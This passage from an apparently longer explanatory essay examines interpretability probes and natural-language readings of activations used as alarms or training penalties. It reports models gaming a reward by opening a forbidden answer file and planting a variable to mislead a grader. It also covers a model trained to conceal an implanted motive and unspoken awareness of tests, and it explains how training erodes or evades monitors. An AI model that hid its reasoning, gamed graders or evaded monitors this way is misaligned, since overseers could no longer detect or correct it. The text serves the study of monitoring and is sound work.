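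Frequent refitting can encourage this kind of encoding. In a small artificial network, the researchers repeatedly found the direction that carried an unwanted feature and blocked it. When they updated the block every 20 steps or less often, the network rebuilt the feature in a linear form between updates, and a linear probe could predict over 90% of the feature's variation. When they updated the block every ten steps or more often, a linear probe could predict at most 1.4%, but a nonlinear probe could predict 99%. The network still used the feature, and its accuracy right after a new block was 0.80, close to the best possible 0.806. Someone using only a linear probe would have wrongly concluded that the intervention had worked.

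That result came from a single run. In five further runs with somewhat different data, the nonlinear encoding also appeared when the researchers updated the block every 20 steps, so ten steps is not a general limit. The encoding was useful only because the network had a nonlinear layer above the block. When the researchers removed that layer, accuracy fell to chance.

### Using the score as a reward, or training through it

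A probe's score can influence a model in two ways. Leaving out the sum over tokens, Fel and colleagues write the gradient of the expected penalty as

∇ω = E[ρ(z) · ∇log π(τ)] + E[ρ′(z) · ∇z].

Here τ is an answer the model has written, π(τ) is its probability, z is the probe's score for it, and ρ turns the score into a penalty. The symbol ∇ stands for the effect of small changes to the model's weights, and E for the average over answers.

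The term with log π(τ) changes which answers the model writes. If one answer scores 1.5 and another −0.5, training makes the second more likely. The term with ∇z changes the score of an answer the model has already written, as in the toy example about explosives, where a smaller first number lowered the score without changing the text. When gradients flow through the score, training makes such changes directly.

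Developers who use the score only as a reward drop the ∇z term. The activations can still change, because every update alters weights that the model also uses to represent text. They did change in the previous section's experiments with Qwen3-4B, which used the probe only to lower the reward.

A stricter arrangement runs the probe on a frozen copy of the model. The model in training writes an answer, the copy processes it, and the probe reads the copy's activations. The model in training can then lower the probe's score only by changing what it writes.

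### What the old and new probes could read

In the reward-hacking experiment, Qwen3.5-9B had to combine numbers into an expression that equalled a hidden target. The prompt gave a range containing the target, and the answer was in a file the model was told not to open. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of attempts in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Fel and colleagues trained a probe to recognise the forbidden action and subtracted its score from the reward. Whether or not gradients also flowed through the score, the model almost entirely stopped opening the file, and by the end of training it solved 96% to 98% of the problems without doing so. The 'hidden' target was always the lowest number in the range, which made the problems easier. The models trained with the probe also left a forbidden solution file alone in at least 99.6%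 of chess puzzles, which they had not been trained on.

For harmfulness, the researchers reused the models and data from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the September study in which updated probes made two models safer. For sycophancy, they used OLMo 3 7B, an open model. It became more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected, even though a language-model judge found signs of sycophancy in less than 1% of its training examples. They penalised the model for relying on the direction that represented giving in, which kept sycophancy near its earlier level and preserved the improvements in general ability.

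The probes fared as follows:

| Experiment | Original probe before training | Original probe after training with gradients | Original probe after reward-only training | Refitted linear probe after training with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (balanced accuracy) | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmfulness (AUROC) | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Sycophancy (AUROC) | 0.981 | 0.931 | not tested | 1.00 |

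Balanced accuracy averages the share of bad cases a probe flags and the share of good cases it lets through, so guessing scores 0.5. Unlike AUROC, it depends on the probe's threshold, so a new threshold might have reversed part of the fall to 0.57.

The shift described in the September study, in which harmful and harmless text moved together across a fixed boundary, can't fully explain the harmfulness figures, because it would have left AUROC unchanged. An AUROC of around 0.6 means that the probe also became worse at ranking harmful text above harmless text. The September study's updated probes turned by up to about 90 degrees from their original direction during training, which hints at the same problem.

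Fel and colleagues tested whether gradients were responsible by adding a penalty from the original probe to a method that scored the text only with a frozen copy. The penalty's gradients flowed through the activations of the model in training. With the penalty, the original probe's AUROC was 0.67 instead of 0.82 on Mistral, and 0.74 instead of 0.84 on Llama. This is good evidence that the gradients did damage, although the researchers ran each harmfulness setting only once.

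The original probe did worse with more training. After 400 updates on Mistral, its AUROC was 0.30, so it usually ranked a harmful answer below a safe one. New linear probes still reached between 0.83 and 0.87. The probe used in training read activations at layer 19, but original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 upwards. Gradients from layer 19 pass back through the layers below it, so training can alter those as well, and the layers above receive the altered outputs. A company therefore can't rely on a backup probe fitted at another layer before training.

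The penalty in the harmfulness experiment also had a loophole, because it excluded any token whose activation grew to more than twice the usual size. Training through the probe eventually pushed tokens past this limit, and after that a low penalty no longer meant that the probe found little harm.

The sycophancy results look the most favourable, but they come from an easy test and a single training run. The original probe lost little, and a refitted one scored perfectly, on 96 pairs of replies built from five standard ways of giving in, such as "I stand corrected", and five ways of holding firm. A search for those phrases would also have scored perfectly. The results show that the model still represented the difference between apologising and disagreeing, but subtler flattery might have been harder to detect.

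### Frozen readers and updated probes

Fel and colleagues got some of their best results with a reader that never changed, although the September study concludes that adapting the probes matters. With that reader, both models' scores on StrongREJECT, the 0-to-1 harmfulness scale used in the September study, fell from about 0.7 to 0.01. With their version of the September method, in which the probes were updated after every step, the scores were 0.16 and 0.19. They selected all of these models from versions that kept at least 95% of their general ability and answered at least 80% of a set of safe requests.

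The two findings are compatible because the September study froze only the probe, while Fel and colleagues froze the entire model that did the reading. They also confirmed the September result in its own setting. With gradients flowing through the score, harmfulness stayed between 0.53 and 0.62 when the model was trained against a fixed probe, but fell to between 0.05 and 0.07 when the probe was updated.

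Updating the probe thus matters when training can act directly on the activations that the probe reads, but it mattered much less when the score was used only as a reward. On Mistral, a direction that the researchers kept recomputing on the changing model also reached 0.01, and the original probe was as accurate afterwards as it was after training with the frozen copy.

The choice of reader also mattered. The most effective reward used the average difference between harmful and safe activations, which is not necessarily the best direction for a detector. The researchers compared readers under an attack that begins the model's answer with words of agreement. On frozen copies, the average difference gave harmfulness scores of 0.04 and 0.02, while the probes they tried gave scores between 0.31 and 0.44.

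With the frozen copy, the selected models refused 14% to 20% of safe requests, compared with 2% to 10% for those trained through a probe. When the researchers extended training from 50 updates to 400 on Mistral and 1,000 on Llama, harmfulness stayed at 0.01 and the original probe still had an AUROC of about 0.85. Neither the harmfulness score nor the alarm showed that the answers to harmful requests had become long moralising monologues or chains of refusal phrases, or that the models answered only 40% and 58% of the safe requests.

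In the artificial network, repeated refitting pushed the unwanted feature into a nonlinear form, which is a reason to worry about frequent updates. The harmfulness experiments show no sign of this. Even when the researchers trained a model against a probe they refitted at every step, a nonlinear probe's AUROC was only 0.02 to 0.04 higher than a linear probe's, about the same gap as in a model trained without a harmfulness penalty. This may be because penalising a score is gentler than blocking a direction altogether, but longer or stronger training could have a different effect.

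### Do the concepts "largely remain monitorable"?

Fel and colleagues write that concepts "largely remain monitorable" in the runs they evaluated, because refitted linear probes recovered them in most settings. This is a fair summary of the language-model results. They also write that the original probe stays largely reliable when no gradients flow through its score, which is a more generous reading. In the reward-hacking experiment, the probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to between 0.87 and 0.90 even without those gradients. Its average error rate therefore rose from 2% to at least 10%, which is too high for an alarm that runs on a million transcripts.

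The researchers also say that each form of circumvention they studied leaves a signature that the matching kind of monitor can detect. This is true of drift and the nonlinear encoding, but complete erasure leaves nothing to detect at that layer. They acknowledge that more complicated encodings are possible. For example, a concept could depend on the product of three numbers and be undetectable from the product of any two. They leave open whether their results hold for the largest models and training runs.

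A company also has to notice that its old alarm has failed before it thinks of refitting it, and it can't tell this from the number of flags alone. Suppose a model writes 1,000 harmful answers a month and the alarm catches 800. After a new round of training, the alarm catches 80. The training may have worked, so that the model writes only 100 harmful answers and the alarm still catches 80% of them. Or the model may still write 1,000, and the alarm now catches only 8%.

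The company could find out by running stored, labelled answers through the new model and scoring them with the old probe. This check takes little work, and Fel and colleagues used it to find the failures in the reward-hacking and harmfulness experiments. But it tests the probe on old text, which may not resemble what the new model writes. The choice of text mattered a lot in the September study. Its refitted honesty probes had an AUROC of 0.99 on examples like those used to fit them and did about as well on another collection of lies, but they scored only 0.69 to 0.72 on MASK, the study's honesty benchmark. A probe on the original model scored 0.73 there, so training was not the main cause of the low scores.

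To refit the probe on the model's current behavior, the company needs new, correct labels. The September researchers used 750 harmful answers. If one in 10,000 of a trained model's answers is harmful, a team would have to review about 7.5 million answers to find that many. Reviewing only the answers that the old alarm flags would save time, but the team would then find mostly the kinds of harm that the old probe still detects, and the new probe would learn little about the kinds the old one misses.

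## How an alarm can keep working after its explanation has become false

If a company's old probe still separates good answers from bad ones after a new round of training, the company has no reason to refit it. But the company may still have to withdraw what it has told people about the probe, because the weights that best detect a concept usually differ from the direction in which the concept appears.

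### Direction and filter

Neuroscientists met this problem when they used classifiers to read brain recordings. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) imagine a surgeon who decides where to cut based on which measurement channels have large weights in a classifier. The surgeon could easily cut in the wrong place, because a classifier can give a large weight to a channel that doesn't contain the relevant signal and a small weight to one that does.

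Their simplest example carries over to language models. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. Harmful intent, s, raises only the first, while alarming vocabulary, n, raises both equally:

activation = s · (1, 0) + n · (1, 1) = (s + n, n).

Vocabulary counts as noise here, since news reports and crime novels are full of it. The concept's direction is (1, 0), which describes how the activation changes when the intent changes. The best detector, called a filter, has the weights (1, −1):

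1 · (s + n) − 1 · n = s.

With s = 1 and n = 5, the activation is (6, 5) and the filter returns 1. It recovers the intent exactly, whatever the vocabulary. The second number contains no information about intent, and the filter uses it only to subtract the vocabulary. But someone who took the filter's weights as a description of the concept would conclude that the second number is as informative about intent as the first, and that a high value is a sign of innocence.

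Looking only at the largest weights wouldn't help. In another example by Haufe and colleagues, the best classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. Alone, the informative channel correlates at 0.83 with the right answer and the uninformative one at 0.04, but their weighted combination reaches 0.92.

Haufe and colleagues also show how to recover the direction from a linear filter. Their method calculates the covariance between each number in the activation and the filter's output, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. If intent and vocabulary vary independently, the second number has no covariance with the output, so the result points along (1, 0), the correct direction.

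Methods of measuring importance can disagree about an input that only cancels noise. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) reports that the covariance method gives such an input no importance, while two common tests, which shuffle or replace inputs and check how the result changes, give it some. Both answers can be correct. The second number doesn't contain the concept, but the filter depends on it, so shuffling it would ruin the filter. A reviewer who hears that a number is "important" needs to know whether the team means that it contains the concept or that the filter depends on it.

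### Two changes with opposite effects

Suppose further training changes the model's direction for intent to (2, 1). The activation is now (2s + n, s + n), and the filter still returns s, so the alarm works without repair. The statement that intent appears only in the first number is now false, because s appears in both.

Suppose instead that intent stays at (1, 0) and the noise changes to (1, −1), so alarming vocabulary raises the first number and lowers the second. The filter now returns s + 2n. A harmless news report with s = 0 and n = 5 scores 10, while a harmful request in unusually mild language, with s = 1 and n = −5, scores −9. If n follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, AUROC falls from 1 to about 0.53, even though the old description of where intent appears is still true.

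| Situation | Activation | Filter's output | Does intent appear only in the first number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (s + n, n) | s | Yes |
| Intent moves to (2, 1) | (2s + n, s + n) | s | No |
| Noise turns to (1, −1) | (s + n, −n) | s + 2n | Yes |

In *Learning how to explain neural networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) concluded from the same example that noise largely determines the direction of a filter's weights. The filter must therefore change when the noise changes direction, but it usually needs only a new sign or scale when the concept's direction changes.

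A company that leaves its filter frozen can't make even that adjustment, so some movements of the concept will still break the alarm. If intent moved to (0, 1), the filter would return −s and rank every harmful request below every harmless one. At (1, 1), it would return 0 for every request. The move from (1, 0) to (2, 1) didn't break the alarm because it added (1, 1), which the filter ignores.

The covariance calculation needs only fresh activations and the filter's output for each, so a company could repeat it after every update without labelling any cases. But a changed result doesn't show whether the alarm still works. After the first change, the result is (2, 1), the concept's new direction. After the second, it lies almost exactly along (1, −1), the noise's new direction. The company would need labelled cases to tell which change had happened.

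### Rotation in trained models

Real networks seem to do a lot of this noise cancelling. Kindermans and colleagues found that in the image classifier VGG16, directions learned from data captured more of the information in each neuron's input than the neuron's own weights did.

A case in Goodfire's 2026 study of training and monitoring resembles the first change. Fel and colleagues tracked the harmfulness direction during training by recomputing the average difference between harmful and safe activations. When a frozen copy of the model supplied the reward, the direction in Mistral turned by about 50 degrees. The original probe still ranked answers almost as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.84, down from 0.87.

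Training through the probe rotated the direction by up to 62 degrees in Mistral and 58 degrees in Llama, and in these cases the original probe did fail. Similar rotations had very different consequences, so the angle alone is a poor guide to whether the alarm still works. Each result comes from a single run.

The old direction would have been less useful as an explanation. Two directions 50 degrees apart have a similarity of about 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. If a team had described harmfulness by the old direction, its description would have only partly overlapped with the new direction, and its alarm would not have warned the team about this.

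The difference between direction and filter also affects attempts to change a model. In the experiments with birds and backgrounds, Fel and colleagues penalised an image classifier for relying on the background, this time keeping fixed the part that represents the picture. Penalising the average-difference direction gave about 90% accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background. Penalising the direction of an ordinary probe gave about 80%, and penalising the filter that best separated the two backgrounds gave the lowest accuracy, 61% to 63%.

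A sparse autoencoder has both a filter and a direction for each feature. The encoder weights act as the filter because they compute how active the feature is. The decoder rebuilds the activation by adding back a vector for the feature, and this vector serves as the direction. Fel and colleagues recommend the encoder for detecting a concept and the decoder for specifying one. A company could follow this advice by using the encoder for its alarm and the decoder for its explanation, but it would still have to show that the model uses the feature.

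### What a model encodes and what it uses

A model encodes a concept if its activations contain information about the concept, and uses the concept if that information affects the model's behaviour. An alarm only requires the model to encode the concept, whereas an explanation such as "the model refused because it recognised harmful intent" is true only if the model also uses it.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested Gemma 2 9B on judging factual statements true or false under an instruction to answer incorrectly. They ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE first by how closely each lined up with the weights of an existing linear probe for truth, and then by how sensitive the model's answer of "True" or "False" was to that feature. The top 200 features of the two rankings had only 22 in common. That is well above the two or three expected by chance,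 but most of the features closest to the probe's weights were not among those the model's answer was most sensitive to.

The researchers then removed features and let the model finish its computation. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27% of the answers. Removing equally large sets that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random sets changed 1%. Removing the probe-only features mainly changed the probe's reading, by 24% compared with 5% for the shared features.

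This comparison slightly overstates the effect of the shared features, because the researchers chose them partly for their apparent influence on the answer. When they chose the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap was smaller, at 12.2% compared with 8.5%. The more useful result is that an explanation of the probe that listed the features it weights most would consist mainly of features with little effect on the model's answers, even though the probe might still be an excellent alarm.

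Removing the shared features didn't make the model more honest, either. In a test on 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". The features push the model towards saying "True" rather than controlling whether it is honest.

A model can also use information that a probe can hardly read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this for image models that count objects. In the middle layers, changing the parts of the activations that correspond to the objects affected the model's count, although probes could read the count from those parts only poorly. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the same parts, but changing them no longer affected the answer. A poor probe score is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use a concept.

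### Removing a concept

To find out whether a model uses a concept, researchers have to change something inside it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes an early version of this test by Elazar and colleagues, who used a probe to find a concept's direction, removed it from the activations and measured how much the model's performance changed. Tiwari and colleagues cite later researchers who argue that the removal must be complete and leave unrelated information intact.

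Removing a filter instead of a direction fails the first requirement. In the two-number example, setting the part of the activation along (1, 0) to zero leaves (0, n), which contains no trace of intent. Removing the part along the filter's weights, (1, −1), leaves

(n + s/2, n + s/2).

The old filter now returns 0 for every case, but both numbers still depend on intent, and a later layer could use that information. Because the removal looks complete, the researchers might wrongly conclude that the model had never used the concept if its behaviour didn't change.

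Even completely removing a component can give a false negative. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites earlier research on backup components, which are normally inactive but take over when researchers remove another component. The model's answer then stays the same even though the removed component had been producing it.

### Copying a concept from another input

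Activation patching avoids some of these problems by replacing part of an activation with its value from another input. In an example from Makelov and colleagues, researchers run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation of one component. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", but insert the stored activation. If the model outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps it recall where landmarks are.

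Researchers often want to know which direction within the component matters, so they copy only the part of the activation along one direction. Makelov and colleagues showed that this can succeed with a direction the network doesn't use. Their toy network takes a number x, computes the three internal numbers (x, 0, x), and outputs the third plus twice the second, which is always x. The first number has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always 0.

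Suppose researchers copy from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along a direction that mixes the first two numbers equally. The runs differ by 4 in the first number and by 0 in the second. Copying along the mixed direction adds 2 to each, which changes (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes

2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

In ordinary use, all the information passes through the third number, which the researchers never changed. The test still appears to be a complete success, because the network behaves as if its input had been 5.

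Makelov and colleagues found what looks like the same illusion in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model had to complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They trained a direction in one part of the network to make the model prefer the other name. Copying activity along that direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average, but copying all of that part's activity increased it by 8%. When they removed the component of the direction that can't influence the output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%.

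A second learned direction, in the main stream of activations that passes from layer to layer, did much better. Its effect was 140.7% before the same check and 127.5% after it. The illusion is therefore no reason to give up on patching, but the first result would have looked persuasive without the check. (Wu and colleagues dispute the account of the illusion as an unused pathway. Makelov and colleagues themselves consider another possibility, that the part contains two real signals that normally cancel, but find it unlikely.)

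Newer work suggests that inflated effects are common. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) trained single directions at 18,221 places in six small language models and compared the effect of each with that of copying the whole activation at the same place. At 16,489 places, about 90%, the single direction changed the output significantly more than the whole activation did. For one film review, copying the whole activation at the verb in one layer produced 9% of the change in the model's answer caused by switching the review from positive to negative, while the learned direction alone produced 86%.

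Part of an activation can have a larger effect than the whole if the rest pulls the other way. If the whole activation moves the output by 1 and one part moves it by 3, the rest must move it by about −2. The usual way of training these directions rewards larger effects, so it favours parts that leave out whatever opposes them. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of the whole activation, its effect came close to that of the whole. The size of a learned effect therefore depends heavily on the training objective, which is an example of Goodhart's law. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing every learned effect with that of the whole activation.

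Patching can also put a network into a state that it never reaches by itself. In the toy network, (3, 2, 1) can't occur naturally, because the second number is always 0. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that a wide range of intervention methods often produce such unnatural activations. Whether this is harmful depends on how the network responds. In the bad case, researchers learn what the network would do with an activation it never has, which doesn't explain its ordinary behaviour.

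### One tool, one piece of evidence

Most reviewers of flagged cases will see a flag and an explanation that seem to support each other, but they won't see any of these tests.

Suppose 1% of cases are bad, and an alarm flags all of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. A flag is then 20 times as likely for a bad case as for a good one, a figure called the likelihood ratio. To update on it, a reviewer multiplies the odds of a bad case by 20:

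1/99 × 20 = 20/99, or a probability of about 17%.

The alarm comes with an explanation, such as "the model's activations resembled those for harmful requests". A reviewer who treats this as a second, independent finding of the same strength multiplies by 20 again:

1/99 × 20 × 20 = 400/99, or about 80%.

Out of 10,000 cases, the alarm flags all 100 bad ones and 495 good ones, so about 17% of the flags are correct. To raise that to 80%, the reviewer would have to use the explanation to rule out about 470 of the 495 good cases without ruling out any bad ones. An explanation that only restates the score doesn't help rule out any, so its likelihood ratio is 1 once the reviewer knows about the flag.

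An explanation that contains some new information raises the probability of a bad case, but by less than independent evidence would. Suppose a second tool also detects every bad case and normally flags 5% of good ones, but was trained on the same labelled examples and so tends to make the same mistakes. If it flags half of the 495 good cases that the first tool flagged, its additional likelihood ratio is only 2, and the probability of a bad case rises from 17% to about 29%. If the two tools' errors were independent, it would rise to 80%. A company therefore needs to know how often its tools are wrong about the same cases, and it can't work this out from their separate error rates.

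The accuracy of an explanation also doesn't show whether the alarm it comes from is reliable. After the concept moved to (2, 1), the flags were right but the old explanation of them was wrong, so a reviewer who rejected flags with unconvincing explanations would have dismissed good evidence. After the noise turned, the flags were nearly worthless even though the description of the concept was right, and a reviewer who trusted flags with accurate explanations would have been misled.

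Agreement between the reviewer and the tool can be just as deceptive. Vadillo and colleagues describe an attack in which someone alters an image so that the model confirms a wrong diagnosis a doctor has already made. The doctor would reasonably take the model's answer as a second opinion.

A company can test whether explanations make its reviewers too trusting. It would give them flagged cases whose true status it already knows, show the explanations to a randomly chosen half of the reviewers, and record how often each group upholds correct and incorrect flags. Suppose reviewers without explanations uphold 60% of the correct flags and 20% of the incorrect ones, while those with explanations uphold 80% and 40%. On the 595 flags above, the explanations would help reviewers catch 80 bad cases instead of 60, but the number of good cases they wrongly uphold would double from 99 to 198. The share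 of upheld flags that are right would fall from 38% to 29%. The company needs to measure both rates because the explanations would look like a success if it counted only the bad cases caught.

A third group could receive explanations taken from other flagged cases. If these reviewers were as easily persuaded as those who saw the real explanations, something other than the content of the explanations would be persuading both groups.

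## Plain-language readings of activations in both jobs

An explanation can persuade a reviewer for reasons that have little to do with its content, and fluent prose may be especially likely to do so. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) produce such prose from a model's activations. Researchers at Anthropic have used these readings to work out why a model misbehaved. They have also used an automatic grader to flag transcripts whose readings suggested that the model recognised it was being tested.

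### What written reasoning leaves out

Monitors that read a model's written reasoning miss whatever the model doesn't write down. In the update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than previous Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

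In one training transcript, an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had to complete a task without using macros (stored sequences of commands). It used one anyway, and put a variable called "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA readings of its activations mentioned a grader and described the variable as a trick to mislead it. None of this appeared in what the model wrote, so a monitor that read only the model's output could miss it. The variable would look odd to anyone who noticed the macro, but on its own it doesn't show whether the model was careless or trying to cheat.

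### From activation to text and back

An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one word of its prompt and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor receives only those passages and tries to rebuild the activation. The model under study stays frozen throughout.

Training lowers the average squared error between the original activation, h, and the rebuilt one, ĥ:

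L = E‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, which adjusts its weights to bring its output closer to the original activation. The verbalizer can improve the reconstruction only by choosing different words, so it learns by trial and error. In the open-model versions, it writes several texts for the same activation, and the text that leads to the most accurate reconstruction earns the highest reward.

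Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. Suppose half of all activations are (1, 0) and half are (0, 1). The average is then (0.5, 0.5), and every activation lies at a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructor returns (0.7, 0.3) for the first kind and (0.3, 0.7) for the second, the squared error is 0.18 and the variance explained is 1 − 0.18/0.5 = 0.64. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

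The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained on three Claude models preserved 60% to 80% of the variation in the round trip. Each doubling of the training steps raised this share by roughly the same amount, so progress was slow.

The squared error doesn't reward a text for being true, or even readable. The readability comes mostly from the initial training. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so the researchers first trained both parts on descriptions by Claude Opus 4.5. They had shown Opus short pieces of text and asked it what a language model would be "thinking about" where each one stopped. This training alone typically gave a variance explained of 0.3 to 0.4. It also gave the readings their style, and the researchers acknowledge that it introduces unknown biases. Later, a penalty for drifting too far from ordinary language helped keep the text readable.

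To check whether readings also became more informative, the researchers used five tests in which they could predict what an activation should contain. Scores rose during training on all three models, though sometimes only a little. On one classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%.

### Finding the cause of a fault

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one such case, readings referred to Russian before the user had mentioned anything Russian, as if the model had classified the user as a non-native English speaker. The prompt mentioned vodka later, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

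They then counted the languages named in readings from five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. The readings named the language of the eventual answer well before the model used it, and rarely named other foreign languages. This suggested that some training examples might have had their prompts translated into English while their answers stayed in the original language, which would have taught the model to guess a user's "real" language from slight cues. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

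This is strong evidence that readings can be useful, because they led to a guess about something outside the model that people could check. It is weaker evidence of what caused the fault. Retraining the model without those examples would show whether they caused it.

A second case shows that a correct reading can be easy to misinterpret. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Some readings referred to deception, but only when the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had worked out 491 in advance and registered the discrepancy as it wrote, rather than planning to deceive anyone. A separate method that traces the influence of SAE features also showed that the model had computed the answer before it used the tool. An alarm that searched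 readings for the word "deception" would have flagged this transcript, and the obvious explanation, that the model was planning to deceive, would have been wrong.

### Editing the text

An NLA also allows a test that a probe's score does not, because researchers can edit a reading and turn the edited text back into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, readings from Opus 4.6 suggested that the model planned to finish the second line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions of the text through the reconstructor. They subtracted one result from the other to get a direction, Δ, and added it to the model's activation at the line break:

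h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the size of the push as a share of the activation's length. Once α reached 0.5, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house". The edit worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd ("that of a mouse in a house of a cat"). A push of half the activation's length is a large change, and it may put the model into a state it would never reach without the edit.

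This result has a simpler explanation than a change of plan. The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the added direction might just have made that word more likely everywhere. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus for a random odd number, with a hidden instruction that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When they edited readings so that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded, the model gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than after a push in a random direction. The edited text didn't name the new answer, so the reading had probably captured something about the reward that affected the choice. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers apparently could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

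These experiments support the part of a reading that the researchers edited. The rest of the same reading could still be false.

### An audit of a model with a hidden motive

In a harder test, an AI agent had to investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with an implanted motive. The model had been trained on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. These included a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to recommending a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal this. The agent succeeded if it found out that the model knew about the biases and was exploiting them.

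Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Without an NLA, agents succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably help in any version of the test. Their features revealed individual habits, such as the chocolate, but not the idea that connected them.

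An agent with an NLA still failed about six times out of seven. Repeating the audit would help, since ten independent attempts with a 13% chance each have a 75% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.87¹⁰). Someone would then have to identify the correct report among mostly wrong ones.

When the agent could search the part of the training data that contained the invented study, search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing. The NLA also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agent found. Its usefulness depended on which layer it read. Explanations from an NLA trained just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while those from NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular biases.

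The verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights contained knowledge of the invented study. Some of what it wrote may have come from that knowledge rather than from the activation it was reading. An auditor who wants to find the motive may not care about the source, but it matters to anyone who uses a reading to explain a particular answer. Researchers could check by feeding activations from an ordinary Haiku model to the same verbalizer and counting how often it still mentioned reward-model biases.

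### Detecting unspoken awareness of a test

Safety tests show how a model would behave in real use only if the model doesn't recognise them as tests. In one Anthropic test, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Opus 4.6 declined to do so in one transcript, and its written reasoning didn't mention that the scenario might be a test. But a reading of its activations contained the sentence "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

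To turn such readings into an alarm, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's side of each transcript and produced a reading for each. An automatic grader then decided whether each reading referred to a test, and one positive reading was enough to flag the transcript. Two of the researchers graded 186 readings by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them. This shows that the grader classified the readings reliably, but it doesn't establish whether the readings were true.

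The alarm flagged 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive behaviour in programming, although the model never mentioned a test in them. It also flagged 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. Anthropic puts the rate for real conversations at less than 1%. In a separate set of 50 real programming sessions, it flagged two, both of which were about designing evaluations.

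A low false-alarm rate in real conversations is impressive for an alarm that goes off if any one of 50 readings is positive, because each extra reading adds another chance of a false alarm. If the readings were independent, the chance of a false alarm on each one would have to be about 0.02% or less to keep the overall chance under 1%.

### Checking an alarm without knowing the right answer

The researchers could not calculate a detection rate because nobody can verify whether a model took a situation for a test. Instead, they changed conditions that should make the model more or less likely to recognise a test, and checked whether the alarm responded.

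Their first check was the comparison between tests and real use. In the second, they pushed the model's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being under evaluation. On all six evaluations, pushing one way made flags more common and pushing the other way made them less common. In the third, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. For instance, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to identify it. Flags became less common or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

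Wording could explain the results of two of these checks, because it differs between tests and real conversations and between the original and rewritten prompts. A verbalizer might pick up the format of an exam question from an activation and write that this is a test, even if the model hadn't concluded that. The check that changed the activations directly avoids this problem because the prompts stayed the same. But it mainly shows that the NLA can detect a signal researchers added, which is easier than showing that the signal was there beforehand. Together the checks make a good case that the alarm responds to something related to recognising a test. They don't show that a flag rate of 20% means the model recognised 20% of the tests, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using the rates only for comparisons.

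The alarm also missed obvious cases. On the blackmail test, the model wrote down its suspicions more often than the NLA detected them. Sampling explains part of this gap. If a model's suspicion takes up 20 tokens of a 3,000-token answer, 50 random tokens have only about a 28% chance of including any of them. More surprisingly, even readings from tokens next to the written suspicion showed no sign of it. An investigator should therefore give little weight to a reading that contains nothing suspicious.

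### Invented details

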